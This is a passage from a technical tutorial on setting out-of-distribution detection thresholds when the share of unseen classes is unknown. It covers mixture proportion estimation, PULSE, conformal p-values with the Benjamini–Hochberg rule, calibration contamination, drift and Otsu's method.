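(1 − q) · F₀ + q · F₁′ = (1 − q) · F₀ + (q − π) · F₀ + π · F₁ = F

which is exactly the distribution of the incoming scores. A share of q with unseen-class distribution F₁′ therefore fits the data as well as the truth does.

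Suppose 1,000 papers arrive and 100 come from new fields. The same scores could arise if 200 came from new fields and half of those looked just like papers from known fields. Subtracting too many known-field papers leaves a negative count at some scores, so the data can rule out shares that are too small, but they can never rule out larger ones.

The recall guarantee needs an upper bound on π, but the data can supply only a lower one. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no useful upper confidence bound exists without assumptions about the distributions, so someone who knows the subject has to provide the upper bound.

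Most estimators therefore search for the smallest share that fits the data. If half the new-field papers are indistinguishable from known-field ones, that share is too low and the recall figure is misleading. In the example with 200 new-field papers, the estimate would be 10% and the algorithm would set the cut-off at 0.355. It would catch 95% of the distinctive papers but only 36% of the others, for an overall recall of 66%.

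### Conditions that make the share identifiable

The smallest share that fits is the true one if the unseen-class distribution contains no portion of the known-class distribution, a condition called *irreducibility*. This holds, for example, if known classes occur in some region of inputs where unseen classes never do. Every incoming input in that region then comes from a known class. If 10% of calibration papers lie there but 9% of incoming papers do, then known fields make up 90% of the incoming papers and π is 10%.

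*Best bin estimation* searches for such a region among the inputs that look most familiar. It calculates the ratio F(s)/F₀(s) for each cut-off s and takes the smallest as the known-class share. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), which applies the method to medical reports, explains when the answer is exact. With known classes as the positive group, the familiar side of the chosen cut-off must contain some known-class inputs and no unseen-class inputs.

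With the two normal curves, 4,523 incoming papers and 5,000 calibration papers score 0 or less. The ratio is 0.905, so the estimated share is 9.5%. This is slightly below the true 10% because 23 of those incoming papers are from the new field. At a cut-off of −1, the counts are 1,430 and 1,587, and the estimate is 9.9%. A smaller proportion of this group is from the new field, but the group is also smaller, so the typical random error grows from about 1.3 percentage points to 3. An error of 3 points is large when the true share is 10%, and would make the estimate almost useless if the share were 1%.

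These calculations give an answer whether or not the condition holds. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) notes that some methods do not use the condition in the estimation and invoke it only afterwards to justify the result. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) adds that irreducibility can fail in practice and is generally hard to verify.

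Hirose and colleagues propose a different condition, which they can test on unlabelled data. They require two features to be independent within a class, so that knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. In a mixture of classes, the two features usually become related because the class affects both. With a labelled known-class sample, one can subtract the known-class part at each candidate share and look for the share that leaves the features independent in the remainder. This works even when irreducibility fails, as long as the features are independent within the unseen class. If several new fields appear together, the features may not be independent in the combined group, since the field would again affect both.

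### Nine estimators compared

Liu and colleagues compared nine ways of estimating the share, first on artificial data like that described above. The true share was 10%, 20% or 40%, and the samples contained up to 1,000 inputs.

- Four estimators used kernel methods, which compare whole distributions without assuming a particular shape. All four tended to give shares that were too high. With few inputs and a low true share, the two that worked on the raw features overestimated severely, and the two that worked on OOD scores did slightly better.
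- Two estimators trained a classifier to distinguish the calibration inputs from the incoming ones and used the slope of its ROC curve. This amounts to finding the smallest F(s)/F₀(s), with the classifier's output as the score. Both tended to give shares that were too low.
- Liu and colleagues' own estimator subtracts the known-class part at each candidate share and measures how far the remainder is from a legitimate distribution. It accepts the smallest share at which the misfit is no greater than resampling would typically produce. It tended to overestimate.
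- Another estimator, adapted from earlier work, used a similar misfit but took its scores from a classifier.
- The last, called SPY, hides some known-class inputs among the incoming ones to see what scores they get. It was the only one that did not move towards the true share as the samples grew.

They then used five of these estimators to set thresholds on the six tabular datasets. SPY consistently overestimated the share, which caused many false alarms. The other four gave similar results, and their estimates improved on the larger datasets. Liu and colleagues' own estimator was among the best, except on one dataset where the detector separated the groups badly. There it seriously underestimated the share, while the estimators based on trained classifiers still did well.

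They recommend computing three estimates and using their own if all three are similar, or otherwise the ROC estimate from a random forest. Agreement gives some reassurance about random error, but all three methods estimate the smallest share that fits, so they could agree on a value that is too low. The tests also don't cover shares below 10%. At those shares, the difference between the two samples is smaller and harder to detect, and even a one-point error becomes large relative to the share.

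### Several known classes: PULSE

So far we have treated the known classes as a single group whose scores do not change. In a growing collection, however, the mix of known fields also changes. If one field doubles in size, the incoming scores can differ from the calibration scores even when no new field has appeared.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, define a setting in which the new-class share can be estimated from unlabelled data. In *open set label shift*, known classes can become more or less common and a new class can appear, but the inputs within each known class keep the same distribution. Garg and colleagues prove that the shares are identifiable if, for instance, each known class has some inputs that neither the new class nor any other known class produces.

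One solution is to estimate each known field's share separately, treating all other papers as a single opposing group, and then subtract the total from 1. This tends to underestimate the new share. The ratio in best bin estimation equals the field's true share plus a contribution from any other papers in the same bin. That contribution can't be negative, so the estimates tend to be too high, and their errors add up. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes the same upward bias and points to a penalty that removes it. If the estimates for 40 known fields are each half a percentage point too high, their total is 20 points too high, and a new field with a true share of 20% gets an estimate of zero.

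Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, uses the separate estimates only to compare known fields with one another:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled papers.
2. Use its outputs to estimate each known field's share of the incoming papers, then rescale these estimates to sum to 1.
3. Resample the labelled papers so that their fields have those proportions.
4. Train a second network to distinguish the resampled papers from the incoming ones, and use best bin estimation on its output to estimate π.
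5. Leave out of training the incoming papers that look most like known ones, in the proportion 1 − π according to the current estimate. Continue training, and update the estimate and the omitted papers as the network changes.
6. Combine the two networks. The second gives the probability that a paper is new, and the first divides the remaining probability among the known fields, after adjusting for their new proportions.

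Suppose 60% of papers belong to one known field, 20% to another, and the remaining 20% to a new field. If the separate estimates for the known fields are 63% and 23%, subtracting them from 100% leaves only 14% for the new field. Rescaling the two estimates to sum to 100% gives 73% and 27%, close to the correct 75% and 25% split among papers from the known fields. The estimate of the new field's share then comes from one comparison instead of two.

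Most incoming papers may be from known fields, and a large network trained to separate them from labelled papers can memorise which sample each paper is in. Step 5 makes this less likely by removing the incoming papers that look most like the labelled ones.

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets by hiding some classes and changing the proportions of the others. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Entity30 also contains photographs. The other four datasets contain newsgroup posts, measurements of mouse cells (Tabula Muris), images of tumour tissue (BreakHis) and images of skin diseases (DermNet). The "discriminator" in the table is a network that separates labelled from incoming inputs without correcting for changes in the proportions of the known classes. Share errors are in percentage points, and accuracy covers both known and new classes.

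| Dataset | Share error, one problem per class | Share error, discriminator | Share error, PULSE | Accuracy, one problem per class | Accuracy, discriminator | Accuracy, PULSE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 33.1 | 0.8 | 83.6% | 47.4% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.8 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 36.3% | 45.8% | 63.4% |
| Entity30 | 39.4 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 50.7% | 43.2% | 58.0% |
| Newsgroups | 37.3 | 17.6 | 6.1 | 52.1% | 50.9% | 62.2% |
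| Tabula Muris | 30.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 85.9% | 73.0% | 87.8% |
| BreakHis | 5.9 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 75.6% | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| DermNet | 31.3 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 46.0% | 40.6% | 48.9% |

PULSE has the highest accuracy on every dataset and the smallest share error on all but CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the separate estimates failed as the argument predicts. A classifier that never rejects an image correctly classified 66.4% of known-class images and 46.6% of all images, so about 30% of the images were from new classes. An underestimate of 29.8 points therefore means the estimated share was essentially zero.

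Garg and colleagues also compared PULSE with three methods that reject inputs above a fixed uncertainty threshold. On CIFAR-10, PULSE detected 88% of new-class images, while the other methods detected 15%, 25% and 41%. On CIFAR-100, PULSE detected 64% and the others between 1% and 16%. These results support estimating the share rather than reusing a threshold from other datasets. But the three methods ran with default settings, and Garg and colleagues report that varying the threshold improved them.

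The published accuracy on known classes is probably too high. For PULSE on CIFAR-10, it is 91.8% and recall on the new class is 88.4%, yet overall accuracy is 86.1%. Overall accuracy should be a weighted average of the other two and so can't be lower than both, which suggests that the known-class figure excludes false alarms, where a known-class input is flagged as new. Counting these as errors would lower it to about 85%.

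PULSE's estimates of the new-class share are off by about 5 percentage points on average, and the true shares in these datasets ranged from 22% to 64%. An error of that size would matter far more in the growing collections of papers. If the true share were 2%, the estimate could be zero or 7%.

Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, tested PULSE at lower shares. They used photographs of indoor scenes as known classes and outdoor scenes as new ones. New scenes made up about 7% of the incoming images. When the known classes did not change, PULSE had an AUROC of 82%, while a simple discriminator reached 100%. When the mix of subtypes within the known classes changed, PULSE fell to 73% and the discriminator to 91%. The test does not show how accurately PULSE estimated the share, but it suggests that PULSE's lead over the discriminator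 in the earlier tests may not carry over to rarer new classes.

Chaudhari and colleagues' own method, CoLOR, reached 98% in the harder test. It searches over possible shares instead of making a separate estimate. For each candidate share, it trains an output to reject about that fraction of the incoming images while rejecting as few labelled ones as possible. Among the outputs with a false-alarm rate below 1% on held-out labelled images, it keeps the one that rejects the most incoming images. Chaudhari and colleagues also prove that the condition PULSE relies on is not enough once drift changes the known-class inputs, because drift can be mistaken for a new class.

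### Allowing the classes to overlap

PULSE relies on finding inputs that only known classes produce. Two normal curves have no such region, because each extends over every possible score. A different group of researchers, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, replace that condition with an assumption about how the classes differ. They take one known class as a baseline, with any distribution f₀(x), and assume that every other class k has the distribution

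fₖ(x) = f₀(x) · exp(aₖ + bₖ · φ(x))

Here φ(x) is a list of features the user chooses, and aₖ and bₖ are learned from the data. The method is *semiparametric* because it assumes a formula for the ratio between class densities but none for the baseline density. The two normal curves fit this model exactly, since their ratio is exp(2s − 2).

The formula makes the share identifiable because it rules out the alternatives in the earlier proof, which mix some of the known-class distribution into the unseen-class one. With the normal curves, this mixing would make the ratio to the baseline a constant plus an exponential, which does not fit the model.

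To fit the model, the researchers start with guesses for the shares and the other parameters. They calculate the probability that each unlabelled input belongs to each class, refit the model using those probabilities, update the shares, and repeat. Each round makes the data at least as probable under the model as it was before, but the process can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so they recommend trying several starting points.

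The method also gives confidence intervals for the shares, which PULSE does not. In simulations with three known classes, one new class and 1,200 inputs in each sample, the true share of new-class inputs was 40%. The method's estimate was typically off by 4 percentage points, compared with 10 for PULSE, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in 94% to 95% of runs. The simulations favoured this method because the data followed its assumed formula and violated PULSE's condition.

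A test on real data is less one-sided. The dataset describes 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges, and the researchers hid the most expensive range, which then made up 40% of the unlabelled phones. Both methods estimated its share well:

| Price range | True share | Semiparametric estimate | 95% interval | PULSE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest | 20% | 20.7% | 18.5–23.0% | 11.2% |
| Second | 20% | 18.8% | 16.6–21.0% | 13.3% |
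| Third | 20% | 19.1% | 17.0–21.4% | 36.8% |
| Highest (new) | 40% | 41.4% | 38.7–44.2% | 38.8% |

PULSE was slightly closer on the new class but made large errors on the known ones. In a related test on held-out phones, it classified 78.9% correctly, compared with 94.5% for the semiparametric method. For someone who wants only π, this test gives no reason to prefer the newer method's point estimate, though the interval is useful.

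The interval accounts for random error but not for a wrong formula. If the ratio between a new field and the baseline does not have the assumed shape for the chosen features, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true share. The theory also assumes that the new class's share is above zero, so the guarantee for the interval would not apply in the later years of the preprint collection, when the true share was zero.

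## Can error rates be guaranteed without knowing the share?

Some error rates can be guaranteed without knowing π, the true share of unseen-class inputs. *Conformal p-values* limit the false-alarm rate for any π, and applying the *Benjamini–Hochberg rule* to them also limits the expected fraction of rejections that are wrong. Neither method guarantees any recall, and both assume that incoming known-class inputs score like those in the calibration set.

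### Ranking an input among known ones

A conformal p-value expresses an input's OOD score as a rank among the n scores in a calibration set:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 19 of 999 calibration papers score at least as high as a new paper, the new paper's p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A small p-value means that few known-class papers look as unfamiliar as the new one.

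Suppose the new paper comes from a known field and its score behaves like the calibration scores. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 2% chance of being in the top 20. In general, a known-class input gets p ≤ α with probability at most α. Rejecting every input with p ≤ 0.05 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. This holds for any share π, because the argument concerns only known-class inputs.

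This is the quantile rule with an exact correction for small samples. It still doesn't guarantee any level of precision, which was 11% in the two-normal example with a 5% false-alarm rate and 1% of inputs from unseen classes.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a user has only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show how far the false-alarm rate from a single set can be from the target. With a 10% target and 100 calibration inputs, there is a real chance that the actual rate exceeds 15%. With 1,600 inputs, it is very unlikely to reach even 12%.

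### Limiting the fraction of wrong rejections

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected fraction of rejections that are wrong, which they called the *false discovery rate*. The wrong fraction in a batch is one minus precision, or zero if the batch has no rejections.

For a batch of m inputs and a target α, their rule works as follows:

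1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with the limit α · k/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Reject the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

Here are ten invented p-values with a target of 10%:

| Rank k | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
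| 2 | 0.023 | 0.02 | No |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | No |

The largest qualifying rank is 4, so the rule rejects the first four papers, including the second, whose p-value is above its own limit. A fixed cutoff of p ≤ 0.10 would have rejected five.

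To see why the rule works, suppose it rejects k papers, which puts its p-value cut at αk/m. Each of the (1 − π)m known-field papers in the batch falls below that cut with probability at most αk/m, so the expected number of false alarms is about (1 − π)αk. Dividing by k shows that the fraction of rejections that are wrong is about (1 − π)α, which is at most α for every π.

This is only a sketch, because k itself depends on the p-values. A full proof also has to account for the shared calibration set, because unusually high calibration scores raise every p-value in the batch together. Bates and colleagues prove that even with this dependence, the false discovery rate, which is an average, stays at or below (1 − π)α.

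The rule needs no estimate of π because it sets the cut from the p-values in the batch. When more new-field papers arrive, more p-values are small, so k grows and the cut becomes less strict.

When π is large, (1 − π)α is well below the target, so the rule is stricter than it has to be. Storey (2002) pointed out that earlier methods ignored what the data show about the number of true null hypotheses, which here are the known-class inputs. *Storey's estimate* uses the p-values above some value λ, such as 0.5. About half of the known-class inputs should have p-values above 0.5, and few unseen-class inputs should. The estimated known-class share is therefore

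(1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m · (1 − λ))

In the table, three p-values exceed 0.5, so the estimate is 4/5, or 0.8. Dividing the 10% target by 0.8 gives 12.5%. This raises the limit for the fifth paper to 0.0625, so the rule now rejects it. Bates and colleagues prove that this version also keeps the false discovery rate at or below α with conformal p-values.

### What the guarantee costs

In the two-normal example, known-class scores average 0 and unseen-class scores average 2. With a 10% target, a large batch and a large calibration set, the original Benjamini–Hochberg rule gives:

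| True share | Cut on the OOD score | The same cut as a p-value | Precision | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.028 | 95% | 54% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 0.0022 | 91% | 20% |
| 1% | 4.1 | 0.00002 | 90% | 2% |

Precision stays above 90%, as guaranteed, but recall falls close to zero. If 100 of 10,000 papers come from new fields, the rule finds about two of them.

The rule's cut at least moves in the right direction as the share changes. At all three shares, it is 0.75 to 0.9 higher than the cut that minimises errors, which suits someone who thinks a false alarm is about 4.5 to 6 times as bad as a miss. With the 10% quota, by contrast, this ratio changed about 120-fold between shares of 2% and 25%.

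No other threshold on these scores would find many more papers at the same precision. For 90% precision at a 1% share, recall must be 891 times the false-alarm rate, and this detector reaches that ratio only far out in the tail of the scores. If half of the rejections were allowed to be wrong, recall would rise to 18%.

Reaching that part of the tail also takes a lot of data. With n calibration papers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a p-value of 0.00002 requires over 50,000 papers. Even a perfect detector needs enough calibration data. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10%. The smallest p-value is 1/1,001, and the limit first reaches it at rank 10. If the batch contains ten new-class inputs that all score above every calibration input, the rule finds all ten. If it contains five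 such inputs, average recall is 3%, because the rule can reject them only when some known-class inputs also have very small p-values.

They also simulated normal scores with the same sizes and target. With an AUROC of 95%, recall was 0.9% at a 1% share and 4% at a 2% share. With an AUROC of 99%, recall was 10% and 43% at those shares.

AUROC is a poor guide to which detector will do well here, because only the extreme scores matter. Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two artificial detectors, each with an AUROC of 90%, when 5% of the inputs came from new classes. One detector found 0.02% of the new-class inputs, while the other found 49.5% because it gave many more of them extremely high scores.

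The false discovery rate is also an average, so the fraction of false discoveries in a particular batch can be much higher than α. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops bounds on that fraction. An unlucky calibration set can also raise the average for every batch that uses it. In one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations with 1,000 calibration inputs, 31% of calibration sets gave an average above the target. Adjusting the p-values to protect against such sets cut this to 2% at most, but recall fell from 56% to 5% or less. With 5,000 calibration inputs, the same adjustment reduced recall much less, from 61% to between 42% and 52%, depending on the level of protection.

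### Unseen-class inputs in the calibration set

Calibration sets rarely contain only known-class inputs. For example, before a new research field has a name, researchers file their papers on it under an existing field, and some of those papers may end up in the calibration set as known-class examples.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that unseen-class inputs in the calibration set usually make the rule too cautious. These inputs tend to have high scores, which raise the p-values of the inputs compared with them. In the two-normal example with a 2% false-alarm target, a clean calibration set gives 48% recall. If 5% of the set comes from unseen classes, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.5% and recall falls to 29%.

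The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the average fraction of unseen-class inputs scoring at or below the threshold is less than 1 − α. Any reasonable detector should meet this condition, unless unseen-class inputs look more familiar to it than known-class inputs do.

Removing the highest-scoring calibration inputs to filter out unseen classes also removes known-class inputs with high scores. The remaining set then looks more familiar than the real stream, and false alarms rise. Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, in which a person labels the highest-scoring calibration inputs, 50 in most of their tests, and removes only those from unseen classes.

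They compared the options at a 1% target on six image collections. In each, the known-class images came from CIFAR-10 and the contamination from other image datasets. The table gives averages over the six collections, with recall relative to leaving the set alone.

| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarms, 1% contaminated | False alarms, 5% contaminated | Relative recall, 1% contaminated | Relative recall, 5% contaminated |
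|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Remove the highest scores | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Label 50 at random, use only the known ones | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Perfectly clean set | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |

Label-Trim performs as well as a clean set when contamination is 1% and nearly as well when it is 5%. Removing the highest scores gives the best recall, but only because it exceeds the false-alarm limit. Fifty random labels are too few for this target because the smallest p-value they allow is 1/51, or about 2%.

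The theory behind Label-Trim allows at most α(n + 1) labels, so 50 labels at a 1% target require a calibration set of about 5,000. The method still controlled false alarms on one dataset when Bashari and colleagues exceeded that limit.

Trimming without labels can work in special cases. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, finds that trimming helps when it removes mostly contaminated points and leaves the score distribution of the clean points unchanged. Trimming the highest OOD scores doesn't meet the second condition, because it also removes the clean points with the highest scores.

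Contamination of the calibration set matters most when unseen classes are rare, because the Benjamini–Hochberg rule then relies on a few extreme calibration scores. At a 1% share in the example, about one known-class paper in a calibration set of 53,000 should score above the cut. If just 0.1% of the set came from new fields, the number of calibration papers above the cut would nearly double.

### When known-class inputs drift

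Everything so far requires the calibration inputs and the incoming known-class inputs to be interchangeable. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes this as a symmetry condition, meaning that the way scores are produced may not give the test input a special role. The condition fails if the detector is calibrated on its own training data or if the known classes drift.

If the distribution of known-class inputs drifts, the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε, as *ConformalGuard* (2026) explains. Here ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If α and ε are both 5%, false alarms could double. Monitoring may reveal the drift but does not restore the guarantee.

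Drift can affect the Benjamini–Hochberg rule more than a fixed false-alarm target, because its largest relative effect is often in the tail. Suppose the mean known-class score in the example rises from 0 to 0.5. A cut meant to give 10% false alarms then gives 22%. When 10% of inputs come from unseen classes, the fraction of Benjamini–Hochberg rejections that are wrong rises from 9% to 35%.

If drift changes only how common different kinds of known-class inputs are, weighting can correct for it. Each calibration input is weighted by its current density divided by its density at calibration, and the p-value becomes a weighted rank. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applies this to simulated particle collisions. Calibrating on ordinary events from neighbouring mass ranges distorted the p-values in the range of interest, and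 a density ratio corrected them.

However, the proof for Benjamini–Hochberg no longer holds with weighting. Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, settled an open question by constructing cases in which the false discovery rate exceeds its target. In one case, with 80 calibration points, eight test points and a 10% target, the rate is 11.4%. The largest weight in that case is 137 times the smallest, and Lim proves that the excess is small when this ratio is far below the number of calibration points. A separate procedure, weighted conformalized selection, keeps the exact guarantee.

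Finding the weights is harder. They should come from comparing old known-class inputs with current ones, but an unlabelled stream also contains inputs from any new classes.

### Recalibrating on the incoming stream

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested 96 combinations of networks and datasets covering images, text and documents. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, thresholds calibrated on known-class training data produced a rate of 19.4%, while thresholds calibrated on held-out known-class test data produced 10.0%.

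Balachandran attributes the gap to drift between training and test data, mainly in the spread of the features. But several of the image settings take their known classes from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, whose training and test images come from the same source. Part of the gap probably comes from the effect that Khosla and Gangadharaiah found, in which data already used to build a detector looks too familiar. A fresh calibration set from the same period would fix that part, but it would not help with classes that change over the years.

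The proposed repair, *certified decontaminated calibration* (CDC), takes the threshold from the incoming stream itself. It has three steps:

1. Compute p-values for a window of n recent inputs against the old calibration set. Use Storey's method to estimate the unseen-class share, then add a margin for random error. Call the result π̂.
2. Set the threshold at the quantile of the incoming scores with level 1 − α(1 − π̂) + εₙ, where εₙ is a second margin.
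3. Apply that threshold to the next batch, then update the window and repeat.

The margins come from a chosen failure probability η:

π̂ = 1 − (number of p-values above λ) / (n(1 − λ)) + [1 / (1 − λ)] · √(ln(2/η) / (2n))

εₙ = √(ln(2/η) / (2n)) + 1/n

CDC limits π̂ to between 0 and 1. If the level in step 2 exceeds 1, it rejects nothing.

Suppose the target is 10%, the window holds 10,000 papers and π̂ is 20%. Without the second margin, CDC would reject the top 8%, or 800 papers. If π̂ is not too low, at least 8,000 of the papers are from known fields, so even if every rejected paper were a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would be at most 800/8,000, or 10%. With η at 0.05, the second margin reduces the share rejected from 8% to 6.6%. With a window of only 300 papers, the margin would exceed 8% and CDC would reject nothing.

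Storey's estimate of the share, π̂, is pushed too low by unseen-class inputs with p-values above λ, and too high by known-class inputs that have come to look less familiar, because their p-values are smaller. Balachandran's guarantee requires the second effect to be at least as large as the first. The user can instead replace π̂ with a firm upper limit on the share, and the guarantee then needs no assumption about the new classes.

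Underestimating the share of unseen-class inputs does little harm when that share is small. The worst possible false-alarm rate is α(1 − π̂)/(1 − π), where α is the target rate, π is the true share and π̂ is the estimate. With a target of 10%, a true share of 10% and an estimate of zero, the worst possible rate is 11.1%. Most of CDC's protection comes from using current scores and treating every rejection as a possible false alarm.

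That caution is also CDC's main drawback. CDC in effect caps rejections at α(1 − π̂) of the stream, and the cap shrinks as the estimated share π̂ of new-class inputs grows. With α = 0.1, if half of the inputs come from new classes and π̂ is at least 50%, CDC rejects at most 5% of the stream and so catches at most a tenth of the new-class inputs.

Balachandran reports results from 1,695 test runs in which unseen-class inputs made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the total and the old threshold gave at least 12% false alarms. CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% against a target of 10%, and never exceeded 7.5%. Its median recall was 67% of the recall from an oracle threshold set with labelled current data. The oracle's false-alarm rate was the full 10%, so part of the lost recall comes from CDC's stricter threshold.

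### Two explanations for the same stream

A better algorithm could recover some of that recall, but Balachandran proves that no method without labels can recover all of it in every case. Suppose a calibration set shows that 10% of known-field papers used to score above some value. Among the next 10,000 papers, 1,450 do. There are at least two possible explanations:

| Explanation | Known-field papers | New-field papers | Papers above the old value |
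|---|---:|---:|---|
| The known fields have drifted | 10,000 | 0 | 1,450 known |
| A new field has appeared | 9,500 | 500 | 950 known and 500 new |

Suppose also that the new-field papers have the same score distribution as the known-field papers that score above the old value. The streams and the old calibration sets are then identical in the two cases, so any rule that uses only this information must behave the same way in both.

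If the known fields have drifted, keeping false alarms at 10% means rejecting at most 1,000 of the 1,450 papers. If a new field has appeared, the same threshold rejects the same 1,000. Because the new papers are spread evenly among the 1,450, the threshold catches 1,000/1,450 of them, or 69%. Someone who knew that a new field had appeared could reject all 1,450 and catch every new paper, with a false-alarm rate of 950/9,500, or 10%.

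In general, a rule that keeps false alarms at α under drift can be held to a recall of at most

α / (π + α(1 − π))

For a 10% target, this ceiling and CDC's median recall relative to the oracle are:

| True share | Worst-case ceiling | CDC's median |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 92% | 81% |
| 5% | 69% | 75% |
| 10% | 53% | 54% |

The closeness of the two columns doesn't show that CDC is nearly as good as possible, because the ceiling applies when new-class inputs resemble the known-class tail. Those in the tests generally did not, which is how CDC could exceed the ceiling in two rows. Balachandran acknowledges that a method could do better on such data.

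The argument is related to the proof that a larger share always fits. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) traces that result to earlier work by Blanchard and colleagues, in which the known-class distribution is fixed and only the share is uncertain. If the known classes can also drift, it is impossible to tell from the data whether there are any inputs from unseen classes.

### Assumptions and labels that help

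To get past the ceiling, a user has to rule out one of the two explanations. A user who is sure that the known classes have not drifted can use ordinary conformal p-values. A user who is sure that new-class inputs will score above nearly all known ones can look for a gap in the scores. Either assumption has to rest on knowledge of the subject, because the unlabelled stream cannot confirm it.

An upper limit on the share helps less. CDC's false-alarm guarantee then holds, but the two explanations remain possible for any share below the limit. The limit does bound the loss, since the ceiling is at least 92% if the share is at most 1%.

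With λ at 0.5, the condition on Storey's estimate holds in both cases, although Balachandran also presents it as an assumption that separates them and says that it fails when a new field resembles the tail. The new-field papers all have p-values of about 0.10 or less, so none of them makes the estimate too low. The condition protects the false-alarm limit but does not change the ceiling.

A few labels are much more useful. In the example, a librarian could read ten papers chosen at random from the 1,450. If the known fields have drifted, none will be from a new field. If a new field has appeared, about a third of the 1,450 papers belong to it, and the chance that none of the ten do is only 1.5%.

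Labels can also support a continuing guarantee. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), a person labels every rejected input and a small random sample of the accepted ones. The random sample is essential, because without it nobody would see the new-class inputs that the system missed. Weighting the labels by how likely each input was to receive one gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate at each threshold. The method then keeps the miss rate below a target and, within that limit, rejects as few known-class inputs as possible. (The paper calls the miss rate the false-positive rate.)

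*ASAT* (2025) uses human labels to update the scoring function as well as the threshold. Its guarantee assumes that the distribution of unseen-class inputs stays the same. If that distribution changes, the paper suggests detecting the change and starting again. It leaves drift in the appearance of known-class inputs to future work.

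## Do thresholds that adjust to incoming data cope with a changing share?

Thresholds that adjust to incoming data often do not cope with a changing share, and they tend to fail when new classes are rare. CDC, described in the previous section, limits false alarms when it resets its threshold. Many recent detectors lack such a guarantee and reset their rule using each *batch*, a group of inputs that they process together. Some split the batch in two and treat the less familiar group as unseen. Others store the inputs they reject and compare later inputs with them. When a batch contains few or no unseen-class inputs, both kinds of detector can treat many known-class inputs as unseen.

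### Otsu's method

A common way to split a batch comes from image processing. Nobuyuki Otsu proposed it in the 1970s for turning grey images into black and white. For OOD scores, it works like this:

1. Pick a candidate cut and divide the scores into those below it and those above it.
2. Calculate the variance of each group, which measures how spread out its scores are.
3. Average the two variances, weighting each by the fraction of scores in its group.
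4. Repeat for every possible cut and keep the one with the smallest average.

For the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, a cut between 0.3 and 0.8 gives an average within-group variance of 0.005, weighted by group size. Any other cut gives at least 0.042.

This average is the mean squared distance between each score and the mean of its group. Moving a score to the group with the nearer mean would lower it, so at the best cut every score is already with the nearer mean. The cut therefore lies halfway between the two means:

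τ = (μ₀ + μ₁) / 2

If a batch contains only known-class inputs and their scores form a symmetric curve with a single peak, a cut at the centre lies midway between the means of the two halves, so it meets the condition. For a normal curve no other cut does, and Otsu's method rejects half of the known-class inputs. (If the curve has very heavy tails, the best cut by Otsu's criterion can lie away from the centre.) The method rejects fewer inputs when the scores are skewed. If they follow an exponential curve, with most inputs looking familiar and a long tail looking unfamiliar, it rejects 20%. The method cannot detect in either case that there is only one group.

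In the two-normal example, with means of 0 and 2 and a large batch, the method gives:

| True share | Otsu's cut | False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision | Best cut for equal costs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.00 | 50% | – | 0% | Reject nothing |
| 1% | 0.03 | 49% | 98% | 2% | 3.30 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 37% | 95% | 22% | 2.10 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 84% | 1.00 |

Otsu's method minimises errors only when half of the inputs come from unseen classes. As that share falls, the threshold should rise, but Otsu's method lowers it, as a quota does.

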